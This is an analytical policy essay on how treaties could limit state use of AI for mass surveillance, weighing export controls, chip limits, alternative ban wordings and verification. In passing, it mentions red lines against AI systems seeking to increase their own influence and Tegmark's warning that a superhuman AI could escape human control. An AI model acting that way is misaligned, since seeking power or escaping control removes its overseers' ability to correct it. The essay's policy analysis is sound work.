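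Beraja and colleagues also found that countries which bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become consolidated democracies. One of 21 heavy importers did, compared with five of 23 light importers. This fits the lock-in argument, but the sample is small. If the imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

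The data come mainly from announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. The researchers also knew the value of only about 5 percent of the contracts. An American company may be less willing than a Chinese one to advertise a sale to a dictator. The researchers checked for this by leaving American exports out of their comparison between China and the rest of the world, and the results barely changed.

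The study supports paying particular attention to autocracies and weak democracies as buyers, but gives less support to a policy aimed only at Chinese sellers. Institutions in these buyer countries also tended to decline when the seller was American, although that estimate is less certain. A government refused by one country can also seek the technology from many others.

### Europe's own exports

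The European Union has had rules for such sales since 2021. Companies need licences to export surveillance technology on an official list, and sometimes for products not on it (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Officials must consider the buyer country's human rights record, and governments must provide data on their exports for an annual public report. The rules cover products designed for covert surveillance, so they apply more clearly to phone interception than to facial recognition cameras on a street. Of the 320 licence applications EU governments received in 2024, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communications monitoring software and 18 for software that breaks into devices, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

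The rules have not stopped sales to abusive governments. At least six EU countries sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with documented histories of abuse, according to trade data obtained by Human Rights Watch and reported in The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). The records in Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) include licences for Circles, a company whose products can track phones, to export to Azerbaijan and Bahrain. These licences show that officials in an EU democracy were willing to allow the sales, but not that the sales took place or that the buyers misused the products.

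Bulgaria had also joined the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States launched with other democracies in 2021. In March 2023, its members adopted a code of conduct, promising to use their export controls against buyers who could misuse technology for serious human rights abuses, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023). The code is voluntary. The law firm Thompson Hine lists 24 subscribing governments, including four of the five EU exporters that The Star names: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Finland. Some of their sales may predate the code, so the sales do not prove that these countries broke their promise.

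Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026) calls for stricter guidelines and more openness about who is buying. The European Commission (2026) began reviewing the rules in June, and a proposal is expected by early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression*.

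### Limits on AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter limits, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of computing power is holding them back.

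Even so, Anthropic said in May 2026 only that American models were "at least several months" ahead. It blames smuggling, such as an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China, and a gap in American law, which restricts chip sales but not the use of chips over the internet. Chinese companies can therefore rent banned chips in South-East Asian data centres. They also train their models on American models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, and its paper is advocacy, but the shortage it describes is real.

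These limits do little about the surveillance that rights campaigners oppose today. Comparing faces with a watchlist does not require the most advanced chips, and China built much of its camera network before the limits began. The limits could do more to hinder the surveillance Amodei fears, in which powerful AI reads everyone's messages and infers their loyalties. But they give China no reason to treat its people better, because their purpose is to preserve an American lead, which would be just as useful to the United States if China stopped surveilling its people.

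### The case for treating autocracies differently

The best argument for singling out autocracies is that the danger is concentrated in a few countries. Anthropic points out that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies competing to build the most capable AI, and its government already uses AI for repression. If the main fear is that powerful AI will make a dictatorship permanent, denying China the chips needed to build it addresses a large part of the problem. Negotiators seeking the consent of nearly 200 countries would spend most of their effort on governments that cannot build such systems, though some could buy them.

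Safeguards also differ between democracies and autocracies. Bridges could sue his local police and win, and British voters can replace the government that pays for the cameras, but a Uyghur detained in Xinjiang could do neither. The trade data are consistent with this view, since Beraja and colleagues found no institutional decline in mature democracies that bought the technology from China. But a country can lose its safeguards, and anyone applying a rule that exempted democracies would have to decide when a country like Orbán's Hungary had stopped being one.

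Supporters of selectivity also object to false equivalence. Police in London use facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist, publish figures on arrests and answer to judges. In Xinjiang, officials used their platform to help select members of an ethnic group for detention. Calling both "mass surveillance" without distinguishing them makes the second sound more ordinary than it is, which benefits the Chinese government.

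This is a good reason to describe abuses precisely and to reserve the harshest sanctions for the worst of them, but it doesn't justify exempting London. Assault laws cover both a shove and a beating that nearly kills someone, and that doesn't make the two equally bad. A universal rule could likewise forbid scanning crowds without suspicion and still treat the persecution of a minority as a much more serious offence.

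### What singling out costs

A treaty, unlike an export control, needs the target's signature. China would gain nothing from a treaty that restricted only autocracies, and it could not expect better treatment for complying if its rivals' real objection was to its form of government. Amodei raises this possibility himself when he describes a stronger version of his position, in which powerful AI makes autocracy an unacceptable form of government. A Chinese official who thought the democratic coalition aimed to end autocracy would see any limit on surveillance as a step towards the end of Communist Party rule.

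Selective measures can also alienate allies. In June 2026 the US administration, citing national security, moved to block people living outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The company abruptly suspended access worldwide, and European lawmakers renewed calls for digital independence from the United States. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the episode as proof that the United States uses AI as a weapon.

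Their article is mainly about a paper on cyberspace that China submitted to the UN that July. In it, China argues that every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, that none should have to take sides, and that countries should not form "exclusive arrangements" or seek "digital intelligence hegemony". Although the paper covers AI and cybersecurity in general rather than surveillance, it shows how China would probably describe a coalition of democracies that kept chips to itself. Many developing countries want access to AI, and China can support them against being shut out without discussing its own police.

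When the criticism is specifically about Xinjiang, Chinese officials deny it. After the 2019 blacklisting, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the human rights problems did not exist and that the United States had invented them as a pretext for interfering. *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* (Ma and Wang, 2019), an article in state media, added a commercial argument, quoting analysts who expected the decision to hurt American suppliers and international cooperation on AI. The Chinese government also makes accusations of its own in a regular report on human rights in the United States, and the edition for 2013 covered the mass interception that Snowden had revealed.

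### What China's own rules exempt

China can also point to its own limits on facial recognition. Draft rules published in 2023 allowed the technology only where necessary, banned it from places such as hotel rooms and public toilets, and prohibited its use to analyse people's race, ethnicity or religion. Zhou (2023), in *Did China Undertake to Limit the Use of Face Recognition?*, argued that the rules would restrain shops, banks and minor officials but not the police, who could set them aside by invoking national security.

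The final rules took effect in June 2025. Businesses generally have to offer people a way to prove who they are without facial recognition, and the ban on cameras in places such as hotel rooms remains. Organisations may install facial recognition in public places where it is necessary for public security. The rules give Chinese consumers some real protection from companies, but they would not prevent the police from watching a suspected dissident.

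The exemption resembles the one for national security that European governments wrote into the EU's AI Act. The two differ mostly in the institutions that constrain their use. A European security service is still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights and to judges whom the government cannot simply instruct. In China the Communist Party controls the courts as well as the police. That supports the argument about safeguards, but a Chinese diplomat can still compare the two texts and ask why only one of them is condemned.

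### Does hypocrisy weaken the criticism?

A critic's hypocrisy does not make the criticism false. If a Bulgarian diplomat condemned phone tracking in Azerbaijan, the licences her own government had issued would not affect whether the tracking was wrong. But they would matter to a diplomat from a third country deciding whether to support a treaty Bulgaria proposed, because they would be evidence about whether Bulgaria would comply with it.

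Research suggests that accusations of hypocrisy sway the public. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, showed Americans examples of foreign governments answering US criticism by pointing to American misdeeds. These replies reduced support for the US position and for punishments such as sanctions. The effect was larger when the misdeed was recent and similar to the one the United States was criticising, but which country replied made little difference. A democracy that scans its own crowds could therefore lose support at home for its measures against China.

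Governments also care who criticizes them. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shame*, studied the recommendations that countries give one another in the UN's regular reviews of human rights. Countries were less harsh on their strategic partners, but they accepted criticism from a partner more often than similar criticism from others. If this holds for surveillance, China would be more likely to accept criticism from Brazil or South Africa than from the United States. Those countries would also have more reason to speak up for a rule that did not look like an American effort to weaken a rival.

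Neither study measured votes on a treaty. The closest real example is from October 2022, when the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, to reject a proposal merely to debate the UN's findings on Xinjiang. China's ambassador had warned developing countries that they could be the next targets. Two governments switching from no to yes would have changed the result, so even a small loss of credibility could have decided the vote. But many of the countries that voted no had close economic ties to China or feared scrutiny of their own records. They might have voted the same way even if no police force in Europe or America had ever used facial recognition.

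### Lead first or limits first

Those who want democracies to act against China disagree about what should come first. Anthropic argues that democracies need a lead in AI before they can get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It wants the United States to close the gaps in its chip controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad, and thinks this could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In its view, China would then have more reason to cooperate, and more countries would want to join the side with the better technology. Amodei's earlier plan, quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, combined military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition.

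Negotiating from strength has sometimes worked. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its medium-range nuclear missiles after the United States had stationed similar ones in Europe. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A large lead gives the stronger side leverage, but it also gives the weaker side a reason to catch up before accepting any limits.

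A lead of 12 to 24 months would also leave little time to negotiate. Even without China and Russia, the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and had not taken effect by late October 2026. It is also unclear whether the terms would cover surveillance. Anthropic mentions AI governance, strategic competition and trade as subjects Beijing might cooperate on, and none of its three recommendations limits what a democracy may do to its own people.

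The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the whole approach. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that racing China to build AI that outperforms people at everything is against America's security interests, because nobody knows how to control such a system. If he is right, the United States could win the race, lose control of the AI, and be unable to dictate terms to anyone.

Amodei proposes another sequence, in which democracies first ban the worst abuses at home and then use that precedent to create an international taboo. He would even treat some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. He concedes that politics has turned against international cooperation, but a parliament can ban mass surveillance of its own population without waiting for China or any other country.

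The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows the promise and the weakness of starting without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and the treaty made the weapon disreputable. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion. Countries may abandon a limit if it seems to weaken their defences against a neighbour that never accepted it.

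Limits on domestic mass surveillance should be easier to keep, because a country that stops scanning its own crowds does not become much easier to invade. Its security service might miss a foreign spy or a terrorist, but it could still investigate people it had reason to suspect. It is harder for democracies to set a precedent that diplomats could ask China to follow. The AI Act exempts national security, Britain is buying more facial recognition vans, and the Pentagon has blacklisted a supplier that refused to drop a limit on domestic surveillance.

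A government could pursue both sequences at once, since tighter chip controls do not require it to keep scanning its own citizens. They conflict only if it uses the contest with China as a reason to delay limits at home. Anthropic itself warns against calling that contest a race, because there is no finish line at which one side wins. A government that promised to restrain itself after winning might therefore never have to keep its promise.

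## Could one rule serve both agendas?

Whether one rule could satisfy both rights campaigners and people who fear lock-in depends on its wording. The four wordings below are illustrations, not proposals from any government or campaign, although the general ban follows UNESCO's 2021 sentence and the domestic ban resembles the limit in Anthropic's terms.

- A, the general ban: no state may use AI for mass surveillance. The text does not define mass surveillance.
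- B, the repression ban: no state may use AI surveillance to suppress dissent or persecute a group.
- C, the face-scanning ban: no state may use live facial recognition in public places, and nobody may build a face database by indiscriminate collection.
- D, the domestic ban: no state may use AI for mass surveillance of its own population.

The table shows which of six practices each wording would forbid if every country involved had accepted the rule. In the Clearview case, an American officer looks up a woman in Leeds. The banned march is Budapest Pride in 2025.

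| Case | A. General ban | B. Repression ban | C. Face-scanning ban | D. Domestic ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police platform in Xinjiang | Yes, though China would dispute it | Yes, though China would call it counter-terrorism | Partly, since most of the data are not faces | Yes, though China would dispute it |
| London police van | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Clearview search | Disputed | No | Yes, because of how Clearview built its database | No |
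| ICE's face checks on migrants | Disputed | Only if officers target protesters or persecute a group | Probably not | Depends on who counts as the population |
| Bulk interception of foreigners' messages | Probably, if AI sorts the messages | No, unless the agency is looking for dissidents | No | No |
| Face searches after a banned march | Disputed | Yes, though Hungary would say it was protecting children | Probably not | Disputed |

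Only the general ban could cover all six cases, and only under a broad reading. The face-scanning ban gives the clearest answer on London's van, but it would leave most of the Xinjiang platform running and would probably not cover the Hungarian plan, which relied on still pictures.

### Leaving "mass surveillance" undefined

Both agendas could endorse the general ban, and most governments have already accepted UNESCO's version of it. But a court would have difficulty applying it, because it could be read very broadly or very narrowly. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, says in Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that any mass data collection that someone asks an AI to look at is, in a sense, mass surveillance "by simple definition". That would include much medical research. On a very narrow reading,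 a camera that looks for 800 wanted people monitors only those 800. If the rule became binding, Britain, China and the United States would probably all want a definition or an exemption before they signed.

Asaro suggests two explanations for the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic's limits left too much gray area. Surveillance may be impossible to define in the age of AI, or the department may want to carry it out without saying so. Negotiators would face the same uncertainty about any government that objected to a definition. They could learn more by proposing specific clauses and seeing which ones the government rejected. A government that accepts a ban on profiling people who aren't suspected of anything, but asks for an exception for medical research, probably really is concerned about the wording, while one that rejects every version probably wants to keep the practice.

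The domestic ban has the same problem and also raises the question of who belongs to a state's population. It would largely satisfy people who fear lock-in if "population" meant everyone under the state's control. Western intelligence agencies could accept it too, because it would not affect their work abroad. Rights campaigners would object that it leaves foreigners unprotected. Foreign governments might object too, as Brazil and Germany did over American spying in 2013. Two allies could also easily evade the rule by monitoring each other's populations and exchanging the results.

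### Banning a purpose

The repression ban would prohibit using surveillance to find a government's opponents, which is the use that most worries people who fear lock-in. Most democracies could accept it without changing anything their police openly do. Rights campaigners could support it too, though it would not stop police in London from using facial recognition vans. Governments that treat dissent as a crime would resist the ban, especially if it included any means of enforcement.

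Its main weakness is that somebody has to prove a purpose. The Genocide Convention of 1948 has the same weakness. More than 150 states are parties to it, including China, Russia and the United States, but it applies only to people who intend to destroy a group. In 2007 the International Court of Justice decided that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but it did not decide the same about other mass killings in Bosnia because the evidence did not establish that intent. A government accused of using cameras against dissidents would find it easier to deny that purpose, since the same cameras are also used to catch thieves.

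The repression ban might also take effect too late. A government could build the whole surveillance system for ordinary policing and break the rule only when it used the system against its opponents. By then it would have good reason to ignore the treaty and the means to silence anyone who complained. Stopping governments from building such systems at all, as many rights campaigners already demand, would be a safer way to prevent lock-in.

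Drafters could make the repression ban easier to apply by naming acts instead of motives. For example, they could forbid police to use AI to identify people for attending a peaceful protest. A court would need to know only what the police did with images of the protest. The rule would have to protect all peaceful protests, not just lawful ones, or a government could escape it by banning a march first, as Hungary did.

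### Banning a technique

The face-scanning ban could be enforced without proof of motive. Campaigners who want police to stop live scanning would welcome it, while those who favour strict limits might want an exception for finding a kidnapped child. The ban would partly satisfy people who fear lock-in, because a future ruler would not inherit cameras already linked to a watchlist. But Amodei's worst case involves AI that reads everyone's messages, which this wording would allow.

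Democracies and autocracies would both resist the rule. Even the EU allows live scanning in emergencies. China and Russia would have to turn off much of their urban surveillance, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to.

Police could evade the face-scanning ban by filming a crowd and searching the recording ten minutes later. To prevent this, the EU's AI Act treats short delays as real time, but it doesn't define how long a short delay can last. Police could also recognise people by their walk or follow their phones.

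"Indiscriminate collection" is another weak point. It clearly describes Clearview's copying of billions of pictures from the web, but it might also describe a national identity database, which holds nearly every adult's face because the law requires a photograph. Hungary's plan and ICE's app both relied on official pictures of this kind. Hardly any government could sign a ban that covered these databases, but a ban that left them out would still let police identify almost anyone by their face.

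### Does a narrow ban license the rest?

A ban on only the worst uses requires little change from most governments, so more of them may accept it, but it risks seeming to approve of whatever it leaves out. This has happened with torture. The UN treaty of 1984 bans torture absolutely and defines it as *severe* pain or suffering that officials inflict or allow for purposes such as punishment. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department, interpreting the American law that implements the treaty, argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Under that reading, interrogators could do many other things to prisoners. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004 after it leaked.

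The same reasoning could apply to a surveillance treaty. If it banned only the persecution of minorities, police could describe any other surveillance as compliant with international law. Some European digital rights groups have made a similar complaint about the AI Act, whose exceptions set out how police can legally use live facial recognition.

Narrowing a list of bans can also remove surveillance from it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit organisations launched in September 2025, describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It gives mass surveillance as an example, but the diplomats and researchers at its workshops converged on six other subjects: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial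 Intelligence* by IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, includes a ban on seeking power, which covers AI systems that try to increase their own influence but not rulers who use AI to increase theirs.

Lawmakers have different priorities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which excludes the United States and China, identifies 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI. Twelve concern surveillance, and nine of those fall outside the six subjects the workshops converged on. Eight of the nine are in the AI Act, and Schwab and colleagues call these the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

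The gap probably exists because a government gains when its rivals promise not to build uncontrollable AI, while a surveillance ban mostly restricts what that government may do to its own people. Rights groups use almost the same phrase as the *Global Call* to ask for something broader. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for red lines to be the "minimum common denominator" and includes biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing among them. It argues that these bans would create no new obligations, because they apply the existing tests of necessity and proportionality. That is a good legal argument, but it assumes that governments share the campaigners' view of what is disproportionate, which the British courts did not accept in Bridges's case.

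### Will a narrower text win more votes?

A modest proposal can still fail if every state has a veto. By the middle of a conference on conventional weapons in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. A narrower ban would not have solved this problem, because Russia objected to starting negotiations.

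When a few states block consensus, a treaty's supporters can sometimes move it to a forum that votes, though powerful states can still refuse to join. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which restricts weapons sales to people likely to commit atrocities. A few days later its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

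Preventing lock-in depends more on which countries join than protecting rights does. If 60 countries adopted the face-scanning ban without the United States, China or Russia, people in those countries could walk through their cities without police cameras checking their faces, which would be a major success for rights campaigners. The ban would do much less to prevent lock-in, because the countries most likely to build very powerful AI would not be bound by it. People who fear lock-in therefore have more reason than rights campaigners do to accept a narrow text if it persuades those countries to join.

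### A core ban that preserves stricter law

One remedy is to combine a short ban with a saving clause, which says that the treaty does not weaken any stricter law. It might read:

> No state may use AI to identify, track or profile people for taking part in peaceful protest, for criticising a government, or for belonging to an ethnic or religious group. Nothing in this treaty permits surveillance that other law forbids, or prevents a state from adopting stricter rules.

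The ban would cover the surveillance in Xinjiang and at the Budapest march. It would also cover ICE's face checks if officers were using skin colour to choose whom to scan, or using the app to identify protesters. It would not cover the London van, the Clearview search or most interception of foreign messages. The saving clause would leave these to other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

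The Council of Europe's AI convention and the torture treaty both contain saving clauses, which leave room for stronger protections in other laws. American lawyers still worked around the torture treaty's definition in 2002, which suggests that a saving clause offers little protection against a government determined to read a ban narrowly. But the treaty did not stop Congress from going further in 2005 and banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners in American custody anywhere in the world.

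A saving clause can only preserve existing law. It would help Bridges, who could still rely on the European Convention, but not the woman in Leeds, because the United States does not accept that the treaties it has joined oblige it to respect her privacy. It also could not stop a minister from telling parliament that the international standard allows face scanning. Drafters could at least add a sentence instructing judges not to infer approval from what the treaty leaves out. This would help in Strasbourg, where the court looks at other international texts when it interprets the Convention.

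The core ban also does not solve the problem of timing, since governments could still build the system and promise not to misuse it. Someone who fears lock-in would have reason to ask for more, such as a rule against linking databases to profile people who are not suspected of anything. Each added rule would make the text less attractive to the governments that the short version was meant to persuade to sign.

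### Separate tracks

The other remedy is to negotiate the core ban and the rules for ordinary policing separately. Governments would negotiate the ban at the UN, where China and the United States can both take part. National parliaments and regional bodies would set the policing rules, which campaigners can lobby over and courts can enforce. Many governments favour a similar division for autonomous weapons, banning some and limiting the rest, though usually within one treaty.

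Neither track would then have to wait for the other. Britain could pass its law on police facial recognition while diplomats argued about Xinjiang, and Chinese objections could not delay it. Supporters of each agenda could work where they have influence. A group that fears lock-in could support the ban without taking a position on whether police should use facial recognition to catch shoplifters in Croydon, and Liberty or Big Brother Watch could continue their existing campaigns.

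Governments might finish the easy track and neglect the other. A minister who had signed a ban on persecuting minorities could claim to defend privacy while leaving police facial recognition vans in use. Campaigners would also lose leverage, because they could no longer withhold support for the ban until the government agreed to limits on the police. The core treaty could reduce the risk of neglect by requiring each state to report every two years on how its police use facial recognition, without restricting that use. Governments dislike such reporting duties, but they are easier to accept than a ban.

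The domestic and international tracks also need not be equally ambitious. If campaigners have to choose, they have reason to start with the domestic track. A parliament that bans live scanning outright strengthens its country's case for the core ban abroad, and the core ban alone would do little to restrain a parliament that wants more cameras.

### Sharing a rule without sharing reasons

Both remedies assume that people can support the same rule for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Some people want to protect endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, and others because a rare plant might provide a medicine, but they can support the same law without agreeing on why. Drivers can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a theory of punishment.

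Sunstein distinguishes three forms of such agreement, and each resembles one of the wordings. People may agree on a general principle, such as liberty, but not on what it requires in practice, which fits the general ban. They may agree on a mid-level principle but disagree about both the theory behind it and the cases it covers, which fits the repression ban. Or they may agree on a concrete result and a modest reason for it, which fits the face-scanning ban. Sunstein is most interested in concrete agreement, because judges have to decide cases whether or not they share a philosophy. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he suggests that people who disagree on an abstraction can move to something more particular, and a treaty drafter could do the same.

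His theory does not transfer perfectly to diplomacy. When legislators agree on a vague principle, a court or an agency later decides what it means, whereas each state usually interprets a vague international principle for itself. Vague wording is therefore more dangerous in a treaty than in a constitution. States can also leave a negotiation without an agreement, while judges must reach a decision.

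Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They argue that people who focus on AI's present harms and people who focus on its long-term dangers could support the same policies without resolving their disagreements. For example, they think both groups could support limits on tools that let authorities covertly shape how people think and behave. The first group would want to protect people's autonomy now, and the second would want to stop a single generation from fixing its values for all time. Stix and Maas present this as a promising area for cooperation, but do not claim that such a coalition has worked.

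They also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the parties' reasons will diverge. For surveillance, one such point is already visible. Some people who fear catastrophe from AI want international limits on its development, which would need policing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the enforcement measures from eight proposals for such agreements. These measures include signals intelligence, interviews, and monitoring where AI researchers work. Someone who wants to prevent lock-in might accept them for the sake of safety, while a rights campaigner would see a new form of surveillance. Two groups that had agreed on the general ban might then oppose each other over these measures.

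The face-scanning ban would survive that dispute, because finding a hidden data centre does not require scanning crowds. It might not survive a wave of terrorist attacks, when people who had supported it for different reasons would disagree about exceptions. Stix and Maas regard such agreements as stopgaps and note that agreeing too early can cut short a debate that might have led to a better policy. They call an agreement on vague principles the "worst-of-both-worlds" because it hides the disagreement without producing any action, and the general ban fits that description well.

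### What outsiders could check

A passer-by usually can't tell whether a camera uses face recognition. The software may run on a computer in another building, and police can add or remove it with an update. Inspectors could count every camera in a city without learning which ones used it.

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns large computing projects, which are easier to find than surveillance systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It describes six ways to check them, including security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller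 ones. The computer that compares faces in a police van uses far less than 10 megawatts.

These methods might be more useful against the surveillance Amodei fears. Suppose a state with 1.4 billion people wanted AI to read 4,000 words a day from each of them, and one chip could read 8,000 words a second. The state would need about 8,100 chips running constantly. Inspectors might find a data centre of that size, but they would still have to learn whether it was reading private messages or running a chatbot. Baker and colleagues think future tools could identify the models and data in use without revealing secrets, but they expect that the technical tools could be evaded until research advances. The state could also use far fewer chips by running a smaller model or searching for keywords first.

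For facial recognition, outsiders would have to rely mainly on records and people. Beraja and colleagues found tens of thousands of Chinese police contracts with facial recognition companies in procurement records that the authorities had published. But a contract shows only what the police bought, not how they use it, and a government could stop publishing its tenders if it knew inspectors were reading them. Export licences can reveal sales to countries that buy the technology abroad, but they reveal little about China, which makes its own.

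Courts can force the police to explain how they use a surveillance system. Bridges's lawsuit made public how many people were on the South Wales watchlists and how often the force used them. Glukhin's case was harder, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or to show him any record. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the police had probably used it, partly because the government did not explicitly deny it. A treaty could likewise count a refusal to answer against a state. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a possible sign of a violation. Such a rule would put pressure on a government that cares about its reputation, but it would not get inspectors into a police station that refused them entry.

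Inspections depend on consent in democracies too. An addition to the torture treaty lets UN inspectors visit prisons in countries that have accepted the addition. China and the United States have not. Australia has, but the inspectors abandoned a visit there in 2023 after two state governments limited their access. Inspectors of surveillance systems would also have to see the names on a watchlist to check it, and if they kept copies, they would create another sensitive database. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits can expose secrets and concentrate power.

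UN treaty committees can gather evidence from exiles, journalists and campaigners without entering a country. In 2018 the committee on racial discrimination, whose treaty China has joined, raised reports of mass surveillance of Uyghurs. China denied mistreating them, and the committee could not force it to change. But the review put the allegations on the official record four years before the UN human rights office published its own findings.

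Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 56 percent do not mention any way to detect a breach, and few of the others name a monitor independent of the people bound by the rule. Absolute bans omit a detection method more often, in 27 of 39 cases. Conditional rules are more likely to specify one, partly because they tend to be in laws that already have a regulator. These figures describe what the texts require, not how well anyone enforces them, but they suggest that a treaty with an outright ban would need to name a monitor from the start.

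The wording also affects how easily outsiders could check compliance. They could check the face-scanning ban fairly well in an open country, where police vans are visible and forces have to answer to courts and journalists, but police in a closed country could break it with a software update that nobody outside would notice. The repression ban has a different advantage, because persecution leaves evidence. In Xinjiang, satellite pictures, leaked files and testimony from people who had left showed what was happening to detainees. Such evidence usually emerges after the harm has begun, and a government that used AI to quietly prevent opposition from forming might leave much less of it.
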